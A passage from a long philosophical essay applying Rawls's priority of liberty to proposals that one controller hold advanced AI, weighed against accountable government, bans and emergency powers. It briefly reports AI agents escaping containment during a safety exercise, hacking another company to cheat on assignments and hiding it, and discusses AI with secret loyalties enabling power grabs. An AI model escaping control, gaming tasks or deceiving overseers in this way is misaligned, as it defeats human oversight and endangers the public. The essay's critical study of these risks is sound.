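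This evidence gives Hart some support, since many people don't rank political liberty first and how much they value it varies a great deal. But it doesn't show that the exchange would be just. Adserà and colleagues suggest that their respondents chose almost as if they were behind a veil of ignorance, but each respondent knew her own tastes and was told what she would earn in each society. Rawls's representatives know neither. The choices were also hypothetical.

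Average prices also do not show that some people would refuse the trade. In the 2023 study, about three quarters of respondents favored the society with elections when the two were otherwise identical. In the study's simulation, everyone's income had to rise by about 500% before most Americans preferred the society without elections. Even then, a large minority would lose a liberty they did not want to trade for income. For Rawls, each citizen holds the basic liberties in her own right, so a majority cannot trade them away on behalf of everyone else.

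### Cures and longer lives

Advanced AI might offer people more than money. Suppose that under Plan B the controller's AI cures most cancers and dementias, and the poorest fifth live to 95 on average, compared with 85 under Plan C. The declining value of income is irrelevant here, because a dying person needs a cure just as much if she is rich. The argument from the moral powers might even favor Plan B. A person has to be alive and of sound mind to have a sense of justice or pursue a plan of life, so if liberties matter because they serve these powers, cures matter for the same reason.

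The experiments suggest that people treat threats to their lives differently from a loss of income. Chu and colleagues found that respondents were 5 percentage points more likely to choose a very safe country without free and fair elections than a very dangerous one with them. Respondents were unwilling to give up elections for more accessible health care, but that experiment varied only who could get high-quality care. It did not include a cure or ten more years of life.

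On a literal reading, Rawls's ranking still excludes the exchange. In §11 he classes health as a natural good, which the basic structure influences but does not directly control. The basic liberty called integrity of the person protects against assault but not disease. Better health therefore doesn't count as a liberty, and only liberty can justify restricting liberty. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects to such strictness, asking why hunger and medical neglect should always matter less than the violation of any personal liberty. AI makes his question harder to avoid because, if whoever controls a technology can decide which diseases remain incurable, institutions do more than influence health.

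Plan B's ten extra years of life do not justify its denial of effective political liberty, as long as Plan C protects all the basic liberties. A defender of Plan B could count those years as a gain in liberty, since they are also ten more years of speech, worship and free association. Counting from a voting age of 18, a person has 67 years of all the basic liberties under Plan C, while under Plan B she has 77 years of some of them and no effective political liberty at any age. Rawls holds that under reasonably favorable conditions a society can protect the central range of every basic liberty, so having more of one does not make up for the absence of another.

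Cures for people who would otherwise die young are a harder case. In a note to §13 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls allows that another principle may come before the first. It would require society to meet people's basic needs, at least to the extent necessary for them to understand and use their liberties. Treating a disease that kills children or destroys their minds plausibly falls under this principle. If only Plan B could provide the treatment, Plan C might violate a principle that ranks above liberty. By contrast, someone who dies at 85 with her mind intact has been able to use her liberties for a whole adult life. But Rawls gives no age at which the need ends, and if most people elsewhere lived to 120, dying at 85 might also seem like a deprivation.

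This exception seems to be the best argument for Plan B, stronger than any increase in the transfers. But it covers only the powers that the cure requires. The controller would have to show that curing children depends on preventing any vote on taxes, the police or public housing.

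## Whether people can accept less political liberty than their rulers have

Rawls's rule in §39 of *A Theory of Justice* lets people accept less political liberty than a controller has in return for better protection of their other liberties, but not in return for money or cures. A defender of Plan B can therefore leave out the $100,000 and argue that people's speech, religion and personal safety would be more secure under the controller than under any government they could elect.

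Unequal liberty is harder to defend than limited liberty. A bill of rights stops majorities from banning a religion, and judicial review slows legislation, but these limits apply equally to all citizens. Rawls accepts them when the added security for other liberties outweighs the loss of control over government. An AI that enforced a constitution neither its owner nor the voters could change would also limit everyone equally, though it would be alarmingly rigid. Under Plan B, only the controller can change the rules, so political liberty is unequal.

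### Extra votes and the ship's captain

In §37, Rawls illustrates the argument with John Stuart Mill's 1861 proposal to give extra votes to people with more education and intelligence. Mill thought everyone would gain from their judgment, including the people with one vote. He wanted the educated to have enough influence to block laws that serve only the uneducated, but not enough to pass laws that serve only themselves.

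Suppose 20 of 100 voters are educated and have three votes each. They hold 60 of the 140 votes, so they need at least 11 of the other 80 voters for a majority. One person would need at least 100 votes against everyone else's combined 99 to have the power that the controller has under Plan B, and Mill's own limit rules this out.

Rawls uses Mill's proposal to show what form a defense of unequal votes has to take, without endorsing or criticizing it. He notes that Mill's own defense doesn't quite take that form, because Mill never says outright that the gain to the uneducated consists of more secure liberties. Without that claim, the argument fits only Rawls's general conception of justice, which lets people trade liberty for other goods.

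Rawls then compares the state to a ship. Passengers let the captain steer because they believe he knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. To the extent that government is like this, Rawls says, the political liberties are subordinate to the other freedoms, and plural voting "may be perfectly just".

### A wiser controller

AI could make the captain's advantage much larger. Suppose the controller's AI understands law and public safety far better than any legislature, prevents most violent crime, gives every defendant an excellent lawyer and warns the controller whenever local officials harass a minority. Suppose also that 1 person in 1,000 suffers a serious violation of freedom of speech, freedom of conscience or personal safety each year under Plan C, and 1 in 10,000 does under Plan B. Over 67 years of adult life, a person's chance of at least one violation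 is about 6.5% under Plan C and 0.7% under Plan B.

This assumes that the controller goes on using the AI well. Herd (2026) gives a reason to expect that in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human. Herd thinks competition for power has made rulers worse, but secure power would make most of them better. Past rulers feared overthrow and death, and their subordinates lied to them. One Soviet official promised Nikita Khrushchev he would triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could get an honest answer to any question and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. Since Herd believes most people have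 more goodwill than malice, he expects such a ruler to improve over decades or centuries of reflection.

Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90–99%, and the chance of a truly horrible outcome under the individuals most likely to gain control at 1–10%. He stresses that the evidence is indirect and that he is very uncertain, and he would prefer that nobody build such AI until people have better plans.

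These estimates are enough to put Plan B's advantage in doubt. If q is the chance of a horrible controller, who violates everyone's liberties, then a person's lifetime risk under Plan B is

q + (1 − q) × 0.7%.

With q at 1%, the risk is about 1.7%, far below the 6.5% under Plan C. With q at 10%, it is about 10.6%. The two plans are equally risky when q is just under 6%, well inside Herd's range. This calculation treats one wrongful arrest as equal to a lifetime under a tyrant, so the acceptable value of q should be much lower. On the other hand, it leaves out the chance that somebody seizes the project in Plan C.

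Herd's essay grew out of a debate with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, published as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). They still disagreed after about ten rounds of drafts over a month. In cousin_it's view, how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on how much more powerful the rulers are. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese. Herd attributes the horrors in the Congo to the rubber trade, and says that a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need to exploit anyone. But cousin_it doubts that being useless to a ruler makes people safe, since the early United States did not need Native Americans' labor and mistreated them anyway. Even a well-meaning ruler might force an ideology or a religion on everyone.

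In Herd's account, the ruler improves largely through honest advice, so the most damaging objection is that rulers like to hear agreement and would choose an AI that provides it. Herd answers that the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. That seems a weak safeguard, since plenty of people knowingly surround themselves with admirers. A commenter on the debate adds that moral progress often comes from hardship, which such a ruler could always avoid. None of this evidence is strong, because Leopold is a single case and Herd is predicting how people would behave in a position that nobody has held.

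Even if Herd is right about character, his argument doesn't favor Plan B over Plan C. He mainly argues that a single controller is less dangerous than a world in which many people have AI that can invent new weapons, which counts against some versions of Plan A. He also writes that a small controlling group would be "much better" if a democratic system directed it, which is close to Plan C.

### Where the comparison with a captain breaks down

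A captain who wrecks the ship may drown with the passengers, but a controller who allows censorship can still speak freely. Herd's point that generosity would cost the controller almost nothing gives us reason to expect large transfers, but not to think that the controller and the public want the same things. The passengers have also already chosen their destination, while a government still has to choose its goals, for example when it decides how much privacy people should give up for safety, and skill at achieving goals doesn't settle which ones to choose.

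Rawls also assumes that others can identify the people with superior judgment. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether people could assess a ruler far more capable than themselves. The philosopher Joseph Raz offers one possible answer. He holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people don't need to follow an authority's reasoning as long as they can judge its record. They can judge a central bank's record because inflation figures are public, legislators can question the bankers and politicians can replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work.

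Rost argues that the checks would fail together if the authority were a superintelligent AI. It could influence the figures people used to judge it, and it might change society so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. Violations of liberty are perhaps easier to detect than bad monetary policy, since people know when the police have arrested them for a speech. But they would still struggle to tell whether they were safe because of the controller and whether that safety would last.

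Controlling an AI with superior judgment does not give the controller superior judgment. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by wise guardians because nobody could have the knowledge and virtue it requires. AI might supply the knowledge, but the virtue would have to come from the controller. The officials in Plan C could also consult the same AI without giving anyone the final say. As Rost notes, the philosopher David Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." Wisconsin's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2016, when it ruled that judges could consult the risk program COMPAS, with warnings about its limits, but could not let it determine a sentence.

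The benefit must also be better protection of liberty, so Herd's prediction that the ruler could make everyone wealthier than kings is irrelevant here. People's liberties must also be secure, so it isn't enough that they enjoy them today. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if no one has the power to interfere with them at will, so even the subjects of a kind master are unfree. A Rawlsian can reject this definition and still agree that a right is not very secure if one person can cancel it tomorrow.

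Rawls expects most of these choices to be matters of degree. A society should limit political participation only until the danger from losing a little more control over its rulers equals the resulting gain in security for other liberties. Plan B goes much further, because it leaves people no control over whatever the controller decides. If elected majorities threaten a minority religion, stronger courts might provide most of the protection while limiting political liberty far less. Rawls mentions the classical liberal view that a good sovereign who respected conscience and the rule of law would be far better than political liberty without the other freedoms, but adds that people seldom have to make that choice.

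Finally, Rawls requires us to judge the inequality from the position of the people with less political liberty. Herd focuses mostly on where a ruler's values would settle in the long run. He acknowledges that the transition could be rough, and jokes that people might have to celebrate the ruler every week for a decade or a millennium. For someone who is 30 when Plan B begins, the transition could last the rest of her life.

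### Consent that a controller has produced

If 80% of citizens voted for Plan B in a referendum, they would have actually consented, but they are only some of the people who would have to live under the plan. The other 20% would have refused, and future generations would have had no vote. Everyone would also lose the power to reverse the decision, since no later vote could remove the controller. Rawls says that the intensity of people's desires has no bearing on questions of justice, so even a very enthusiastic majority would not settle whether the plan is just.

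Rawls's rule depends on hypothetical rather than actual consent. The test is whether people with less political liberty would accept the inequality if they considered the whole system of liberties as citizens at a constitutional convention. This protects people who vote for a plan because they are frightened or misinformed. But it also tempts rulers to claim that their subjects would accept the inequality if they understood it. To prevent this, the reasons given for the inequality must concern the subjects' own liberties, and the subjects must be able to check those reasons.

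A controller could also use advanced AI to produce people's consent. Suppose every citizen under Plan B talks to the controller's assistant each day, and approval of the plan rises from 40% to 95% in five years. The approval is sincere, and many people say they are glad to have changed their minds.

Rawls considers a similar case in §39. Two people in full possession of their reason hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and some psychological process could convert each of them to the other's view against their wishes. Rawls says that we may not subject them to this process, even if both would later accept their new beliefs conscientiously. Others may override a person's wishes only when her reason or will has evidently failed, as after a serious injury, and they must be guided by justice and by what they know of her own lasting aims. An ordinary voter's ignorance about taxes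 is not such a failure.

Herd takes a milder view in a reply to a comment on the debate. He says a ruler who wanted admiration could have the AI make everyone think highly of him, and that this need not be very harmful in itself, though he thinks it fits poorly with the ordinary wish for approval. For Rawls, imposing these beliefs is wrong even if they do no harm.

Most AI persuasion would be less crude than Rawls's example. If the assistant gives people accurate information and good arguments, and they can also hear the controller's opponents, their change of mind deserves respect. It deserves much less if the assistant hides its purpose, exploits their fears or keeps trying new approaches until they agree. There is also a problem of evidence. If the assistant could bring approval to 95% whether or not Plan B protected people's liberties, then approval of 95% is no evidence that it does.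 (Whether people would still support the plan if they knew all this is a question about its long-run stability.)

### Whether political liberty is only a means

Plan B is easier to defend if political liberty matters only because it protects other liberties, since people would then have nothing to regret if a controller protected those other liberties better. Rawls gives this view some support. In §39 he says that the case for certain political liberties is "less compelling" than that for liberty of conscience, and in *Justice as Fairness* he still allows that they may have less intrinsic value than freedom of thought. But in §37 he denies that equal political liberty is solely a means. He argues that it also strengthens citizens' sense of their own worth and teaches them to consider interests other than their own.

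Steven Wall, in *Rawls and the Status of Political Liberty* (2006), argues that Rawls fails to justify giving the political liberties special status. In *Political Liberty: Who Needs It?* (2012), Jason Brennan goes further and doubts that these liberties are worth much to most people who have them. Elsewhere he argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting participation. If Wall and Brennan are right, the public loses less under Plan B than it first appears, but a defender of the plan still has to show that the other liberties are safer under it.

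In *Reconceiving Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, Krishnamurthy (2012) defends the political liberties by appealing to citizens' interest in developing their two moral powers. She adds an argument from self-respect in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*. Citizens are equals because they have these powers, and a society respects them as equals by giving their judgments about justice equal weight. A society that denies a racial minority the vote when it could easily include them treats their views as less valuable than other people's, so nobody in the original position would risk being in that minority.

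The same reasoning counts against Plan B, because Plan C is available and would give weight to everyone's views. A critic could reply that unequal influence is not always an insult, since patients don't feel degraded when a surgeon decides how to operate. But patients can refuse the operation or find another surgeon.

In *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, Estlund instead reads Rawls's theory as containing only a presumption in favor of equal votes, which gives way whenever unequal votes would better protect the other liberties, especially for people with fewer votes. He points out that Rawls treats opportunity and income similarly, allowing inequalities that benefit the people who have least. On this reading, unequal voting could be justified without a catastrophe. Estlund is interpreting Rawls, not recommending rule by the wise, which he has argued against elsewhere. He also warns that people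 might fiercely resist plural voting or abuse it. His reading fits §37 well, since Rawls explicitly says there that plural voting could be just. Krishnamurthy better explains why people might reasonably refuse it even if their other liberties were safe.

### Whether the final version closes the opening

Rawls's last statement of the first principle, in *Justice as Fairness*, no longer includes the clause about a less than equal liberty that people could accept. In §32, he writes that society must secure the final scheme of liberties equally for all citizens. In §45, he writes that the liberties are the same for everyone, so the question of compensating for a lesser liberty does not arise. This suggests that he no longer allowed for unequal liberty, even if those with less could accept it.

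The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Rawls had made nearly the same remark about compensation in *A Theory of Justice*, a few sections before he discussed Mill. Estlund suggests that a scheme can be the same for all in the way that a job is open to all, where everyone faces the same rules but not everyone qualifies. This is a natural reading of the earlier book but a strained reading of the later one, which demands equality without anything like the discussion of Mill.

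The guarantee of fair value might also forbid unequal votes. Estlund argues that it excludes political inequality based on wealth or social power but not inequality based on better judgment. Mill's proposal, for instance, would give a rich graduate and a poor one the same number of votes. Estlund disagrees with Wall, who takes the guarantee to protect equal voting as well. Rawls's text doesn't easily settle the dispute because, as Edmundson argues in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020), Rawls never clearly explains why the representatives in the original position would choose the guarantee.

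Plan B fails on either interpretation. Its controller has the final say because he holds the AI, and an equally able and motivated citizen who doesn't hold it has no comparable chance of influence. Mill himself opposed giving extra votes to people with property, except as a temporary measure. A defender could redesign the plan so that society chose the controller by an open test of judgment that rich and poor had the same chance of passing. On Estlund's reading, Rawls's theory might permit this in principle, but only if the controller protected everyone else's liberties better than the removable heads of Plan C could with the same AI.

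## Suspending liberties for security during an AI transition

The comparisons so far assume that Plan C could protect everyone's basic liberties. A would-be controller may deny this, and Rawls's ranking doesn't apply in full where a society really cannot establish those liberties. The controller might argue that the society is too poor for full liberty, that it must give up some liberty to prevent a catastrophe, or that exclusive control is a temporary step toward full liberty.

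### When conditions are favorable enough

Conditions are reasonably favorable when a society could establish the basic liberties if it had the will. In his lecture on the basic liberties, Rawls says these conditions depend on a society's culture, traditions and skill in running institutions, as well as its wealth. In §13 of *Justice as Fairness* he adds that when conditions are favorable, any remaining barriers to constitutional government come mostly from the political culture and powerful interests, not from a lack of money, education or skill. Culture therefore seems to be both one of the conditions and a possible barrier once they are met, which leaves the definition somewhat unclear.

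Under the clause about political will, rulers cannot use obstacles they created as an excuse. For example, a controller who cancels elections cannot then argue that the society is unable to hold them. AI wealth would not guarantee favorable conditions. A country could double its income in five years while its judges and legislators lost the ability to understand the systems they relied on.

Rawls developed the ranked principles for what he calls ideal theory, which describes a just society whose members generally comply with its principles. Nonideal theory covers natural and historical limits on what a society can do, as well as injustice people commit. Rawls concedes in §39 of *A Theory of Justice* that the principles may not hold in these cases, but he still uses their ranking to decide which injustices are most urgent.

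An AI transition could be dangerous because nobody knows how to control a new system, because a developer knowingly puts everyone at risk, or both. The obvious response to a reckless developer is to restrain it, and it would be strange to give it power over everyone else instead. Rawls says in §35 that a society may restrict an intolerant sect when others sincerely and with good reason believe that it threatens their security and their free institutions.

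### A society too poor for full liberty

The principle of basic needs, which may come before the first principle, gives the argument from poverty some support. Rawls cites a version by the philosopher R. G. Peffer. People who are starving or have never been to school can make little use of a vote or a free press, so a society may have to feed and educate them first. But the principle gives no priority to income beyond what basic needs require, and in a normal economy even the $40,000 that the poorest fifth receive under Plan A is far above that level.

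Suppose instead that the poorest fifth of a country live on $400 a year, and a controller offers them schools, clinics and $5,000 each. Rawls would still ask why building clinics requires an end to elections. His ranking can apply to poor societies too, and he cites the economists Amartya Sen, Jean Drèze and Partha Dasgupta in support.

If the country really cannot secure every liberty at once, it should secure the more central ones first. Rawls thinks that unequal political liberty might have been permissible in the eighteenth century, but that serfdom, slavery and religious intolerance were not. By the same reasoning, a desperately poor country might postpone national elections, but its poverty would not justify banning a religion.

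The argument from poverty also weakens as the controller reduces poverty. Once everyone has enough food and schooling to use their liberties, poverty is no longer a reason to withhold them. The expense of elections isn't a reason either if the controller can pay the poorest fifth $100,000 a year.

### Giving up liberty to prevent a catastrophe

The argument from danger has better evidence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that many employees doubt their companies can safely release their strongest models, and that these models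 have been hard or impossible to control in internal tests.

In §34, Rawls allows the government to restrict liberty of conscience only when it expects damage to public order that is reasonably certain or imminent, and only on the basis of evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. A would-be controller will find this standard difficult to meet if most of its evidence comes from secret models that only its own staff have tested, because the public can't check that evidence. Independent inspectors could help, provided the controller did not choose them.

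Rawls accepts some harsh security measures. In §38 he imagines rival religious sects gathering weapons for a civil war. The government bans firearms and treats a gun found in someone's house as sufficient evidence of guilt, unless the resident can show that someone else put it there. Innocent people might go to prison under this law, but citizens could accept it because they would lose less liberty than in the war it may prevent, at least if the penalties were not too severe. A similar law might punish anyone found with a stolen copy of a dangerous model. It would apply to everyone, and citizens would remain free to repeal it.

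Governments have more freedom to restrict AI development than this example suggests, because building AI, like owning it, is not one of Rawls's basic liberties. Lawmakers may therefore weigh a ban on training very powerful models against the income and cures it would delay. But arguing about the ban is political speech, and so is telling the public that a company has lost control of a model. A law could forbid an engineer to build the model and still let her argue that someone should. Publishing instructions for a weapon is probably closer to building than to arguing, though some cases in between will be difficult.

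Rawls lets a government restrict political speech only in what he calls "a constitutional crisis of the requisite kind". In such a crisis, free institutions cannot work or take the steps needed to preserve themselves, and there is no other way to prevent the loss of freedom of thought or other basic liberties. A war or a threat to destroy the state is not enough by itself. Rawls points out that the United States held free elections in 1862–64, during its civil war, and says it has never faced a crisis that would have justified suppressing political speech.

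This test is very different from weighing expected harms. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court adopted a formula from the judge Learned Hand, which asks whether the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, justifies the restriction needed to avoid it. If p is the probability of the evil, D the harm it would do and L the loss from restricting speech, the formula permits the restriction when

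p × D > L.

A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people gives an expected loss of 8,000 lives. A formula that weighs free speech against expected loss could then justify silencing many people over a very remote danger. Rawls objects that such a formula treats free speech as just another value to add to the total. He thinks people must be free to discuss dangerous decisions in particular, such as whether to give up nuclear weapons while a rival keeps them. Whether to pause AI development while a rival continues is a similar decision.

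An AI disaster could still meet Rawls's test. He says that a country with a vigorous democratic tradition need never face a constitutional crisis unless something overwhelms it from outside, and an AI system that disabled communications and seized control of the police might do that within hours. A legislature could prepare by authorizing an agency to shut down data centers immediately, subject to later review. If that procedure would work, there is no need to suspend democracy. But Rawls admits that he has no systematic account of the difference between an emergency and a constitutional crisis. He relies on historical cases, and none of them involved a danger that developed as quickly as software can act.

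### A limit on everyone or permission for one

If advanced AI is too dangerous for many companies to build, a society could stop everyone from building it or allow only one actor to continue. Rawls finds it easier to justify limits that bind everyone equally, because each citizen can weigh the security she gains against the liberty she gives up.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, takes the first approach. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no "person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence, and advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. People who tried to evade these limits could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements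 to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

Some people at these companies are considering a different answer. Mills describes a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps while selling outsiders products based on them. Others in the debate question whether companies should train new models at all. The options differ in who may continue and who can end the restriction:

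| Measure | Who may continue with the restricted AI | Who or what can end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the bill | Nobody may develop it | New federal rules and reviews |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody | Congress, by changing the law |
| Internal use only | The company | The company |
| Plan B | The controller | The controller |

Keeping a model internal restricts everyone except the people who already control it. It could prevent outsiders from misusing the model, but it wouldn't stop the model from escaping or the company from misusing it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If they are right, internal-only use would leave the most dangerous systems with executives whose judgment some of their own staff distrust.

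Exclusive permission can be just. If a government licenses only one laboratory to handle a deadly virus, nobody loses a basic liberty, because the government can withdraw the license. A single AI project under similar control would resemble Plan C. Exclusive permission creates unequal political liberty when the permitted actor gains power over public decisions and others cannot take that power away.

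However, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors' own account of the bill implies that AI already in use has traits it would ban. The definition in their summary covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. Rawls says in §38 that vague criminal laws restrict liberty because people cannot tell what they are free to do. An engineer facing 20 years in prison needs to know which systems count. This objection calls for a more precise definition and does not support giving one company exclusive control. The ban's permanence is less of a problem, since Rawls requires restrictions to lead toward their own removal only when they limit basic liberties.

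### The danger of having many developers

The best argument for exclusive control starts from the possibility that a ban would fail. A foreign rival might continue in secret, and perhaps only someone with more advanced AI could detect and stop it. If somebody is going to build the technology anyway, the number of builders matters. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that kills almost everyone, independently of the others. With ten developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

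1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

With one developer, the risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Dead people have no liberties, so this argument appeals to liberty, as Rawls's rule requires. Rawls also says in §35 that justice does not require people to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence.

But the calculation favors having a single project, and Plan C also has just one. To defend Plan B, the controller has to show that accountability is dangerous. Perhaps legislators would leak secrets, or voters would replace a careful leader with a reckless one. If such problems raised the yearly risk from 1% to 1.5%, the ten-year risk would rise from about 10% to 14%. That difference is enormous when the harm is the death of almost everyone, and someone who cared only about minimizing the chance of extinction would choose Plan B.

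A Rawlsian can accept these figures and still ask whether a smaller restriction would remove most of the extra risk. For example, a few legislators could review the project in secret, and removing its head could require a two-thirds vote. Elected governments could keep control over housing and taxes, because keeping a model secure does not require power over either. The controller's argument works only if all such measures fail, and even then it justifies only the powers needed to prevent the catastrophe. The controller would also have to show that accountability increases the danger more than it reduces it, since a controller whom nobody can remove may be reckless too.

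### Whether the controller would give the power back

A controller might reply that these restrictions are temporary and full liberty will return once the danger has passed. Rawls allows such a transition only if it really leads to full liberty. In §39, he considers city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war but agree to enslave them instead. He thinks this improvement might be defensible if the slavery is not hereditary or too severe, since everyone risks capture and the states will presumably move on to exchanging prisoners. Plan B lacks these features. The controller doesn't share the risk of becoming powerless, and Plan C is already available as a better arrangement, unless accountability really would be disastrous.

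Emergency rulers have usually needed soldiers, police officers and officials who could refuse to obey. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours warns in *AI-enabled power grabs* that AI could remove this check. Automated forces might never refuse an unlawful order, and a leader could use AI surveillance to subdue the opposition. AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public while serving one person or a small group. The person they secretly serve might then resign publicly, hand the systems to an elected government and continue to command them.

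The controller's promise also has no clear end date. Dangerous AI will remain possible as long as people know how to build it, so a controller can always say the emergency continues. A sincere controller may even believe this, especially after years of hearing about attacks the AI has prevented.

Better safeguards might make the promise credible. 80,000 Hours recommends inspections for secret loyalties and several independent authorizations for extreme military actions. A society could also require the legislature to renew the controller's access to computing power every six months. But if these safeguards work, others can remove the controller and the arrangement is no longer Plan B, while if they fail, nobody can be confident that the restriction will ever end.

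If a catastrophe is so close that there is no time to build safeguards, exclusive control might be the least unjust option available. Rawls allows in §38 that people can sometimes only limit injustice, not avoid it. That would excuse the emergency measures but would not entitle the controller to keep the power afterward. A society that foresees this danger also has reason to build the safeguards before it develops the AI.

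## Whether citizens keep a fair chance of political influence

Under Plans A and C, everyone can vote for the people who make the laws on AI, but the candidates, the public debate and the government's options may still all suit whoever owns the AI. This matters under Rawls's guarantee of fair value, which concerns what people can do with their political liberties as well as whether they have them.

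The guarantee also matters for a milder version of Plan B, in which the controller leaves elections, taxes and the police alone and keeps only the most advanced AI and the wealth it produces. People would vote and speak as before, so a defender could argue that nobody has lost a basic liberty.

### What a liberty is worth

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguishes a liberty from its worth, which is how useful the liberty is to the person who has it. Two people have the same freedom of speech if the law protects them in the same way, even if one owns a television station and the other can't afford a printer. The worth of that freedom to each of them depends largely on their income, wealth and position.

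The philosopher Norman Daniels attacked the distinction between liberty and its worth in *Equal Liberty and Unequal Worth of Liberty* (1975). A liberty that someone cannot use does little for her, so representatives in the original position who insist on equal liberties seem to have the same reason to insist on equal worth. Socialists had long complained, similarly, that poor people in a capitalist democracy have rights only on paper.

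In §45 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls grants that the distinction is only a definition and doesn't answer the complaint. For most liberties, his answer is the difference principle, which makes them worth as much as possible to the people who have least. For the political liberties, he adds the guarantee of fair value, which keeps their worth roughly equal for everyone.

A fair chance of political influence doesn't require equal influence. A dull speaker may persuade fewer people than a good one, and someone who prefers gardening to politics may have no influence. In §36 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls expects only a small fraction of citizens to spend much time on politics, but he thinks this fraction should come more or less equally from all parts of society.

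Comparing only people who are equally able and motivated leaves a loophole. If poor children never learn to argue in public, or grow up believing that politics is hopeless, few poor adults will be as able and motivated as rich ones, and the guarantee might seem to require nothing for the rest of the poor. In *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, Edmundson closes this loophole by applying the guarantee twice. People from different classes must have roughly equal chances of developing political skill and motivation, and those who do develop them must have roughly equal chances of influence.

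### Why only the political liberties get the guarantee

In §46 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls argues against guaranteeing the fair value of every basic liberty. If this meant equal incomes, it would rule out inequalities that society needs to work efficiently. If it meant a minimum income, the difference principle would already provide one. If it meant giving people whatever their deepest beliefs require, a religion whose members must build cathedrals would get far more public money than one whose members pray at home. Rawls expects that this would cause bitter conflict.

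Politics has what Rawls calls "limited space", because a legislature has a fixed number of seats and voters can pay attention to only so many candidates and proposals. Worship doesn't have this limit, since a cathedral doesn't stop the neighbors from praying. In politics, people with greater means can combine to crowd out everyone else, and Rawls says the difference principle is "presumably" not enough to prevent this.

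A simple model supports him. Suppose a group's share of voters' attention equals its share of political spending. If the group spends x and its opponents spend y, its share is

s = x / (x + y).

Suppose a group of poor citizens and the owner of an AI company each spend $100,000 to influence politics, and so each get half the attention. AI then makes everyone richer. The citizens can now spend $200,000 and the owner $1.8 million, so the citizens' share of the attention falls to 10%. This change could satisfy the difference principle, because the poor have twice as much money. They can travel more and buy more books, so some of their other liberties are worth more to them, but their political liberties are worth less.

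The word "presumably" is still needed, because large numbers of people with moderate incomes can sometimes match a rich opponent. A country of 340 million people has 68 million in its poorest fifth. If each of them gave $100 of the $100,000 a year they receive under Plan B, they would raise $6.8 billion, close to the cost of an entire US congressional election. But they would have to agree on what they want, and each of them has a reason to let the others pay. The controller decides alone and can immediately double his own spending in response.

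The philosopher Jan Narveson raises the more basic objection that influence is not compulsion. Voters remain free to choose any available option however much money the rich spend, so he doubts that fair value can justify many of the restrictions Rawls considers. This is a good reason not to treat every successful advertisement as an injustice. But wealth also affects which options are available, since the candidates a voter chooses between may all have needed the same donor. As Thomas (2019) notes in *Edmundson on Neo-Liberalism*, very rich people can control media companies, flood public debate with their own messages, pay for other people's campaigns or run for office themselves.

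### How to check an arrangement

Rawls leaves it to others to decide which institutions would secure fair value. His discussion and the literature on wealth and power suggest four things to examine in any arrangement for AI:

| What to check | Evidence to collect | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of office | Class origins of candidates and officeholders | People from poor families seldom run or win |
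| Campaign money | Share of spending that comes from AI owners | Serious candidates need the owners' support |
| Media and agenda | Who chooses what news services and AI assistants show voters | Popular proposals that would hurt the owners get little discussion |
| Dependence | How soon the government could replace the owner's systems | Officials can't afford to refuse the owner's requests |

Chances of holding office are the easiest to check. If people who grew up in the poorest fifth of families hold 2% of the seats in a legislature, they have a tenth of their proportional share. A gap that large needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the system is unfair, since they might be less interested in politics for reasons unrelated to class.

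Dependence is easier to miss because the owner may never ask for anything. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) describes how private companies can limit a government's choices without bribing or lobbying anyone. If companies can easily move abroad, for example, governments might not set the taxes their citizens want. Politicians in poor areas also give tax breaks to companies that promise jobs.

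Suppose a country's hospitals, tax office and army all run on one company's models, and replacing them would take three years. A legislator who proposes a tax on the company has to consider what would happen if the company withdrew its services, even if its executives have never threatened to do so. If a second supplier could take over within a month, the company would be just as rich but have much less power. Furendal argues that sharing the profits from AI does not remove this power. He also doubts that regulation is enough, because a powerful enough company could undermine it.

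### Whether governments respond more to the rich

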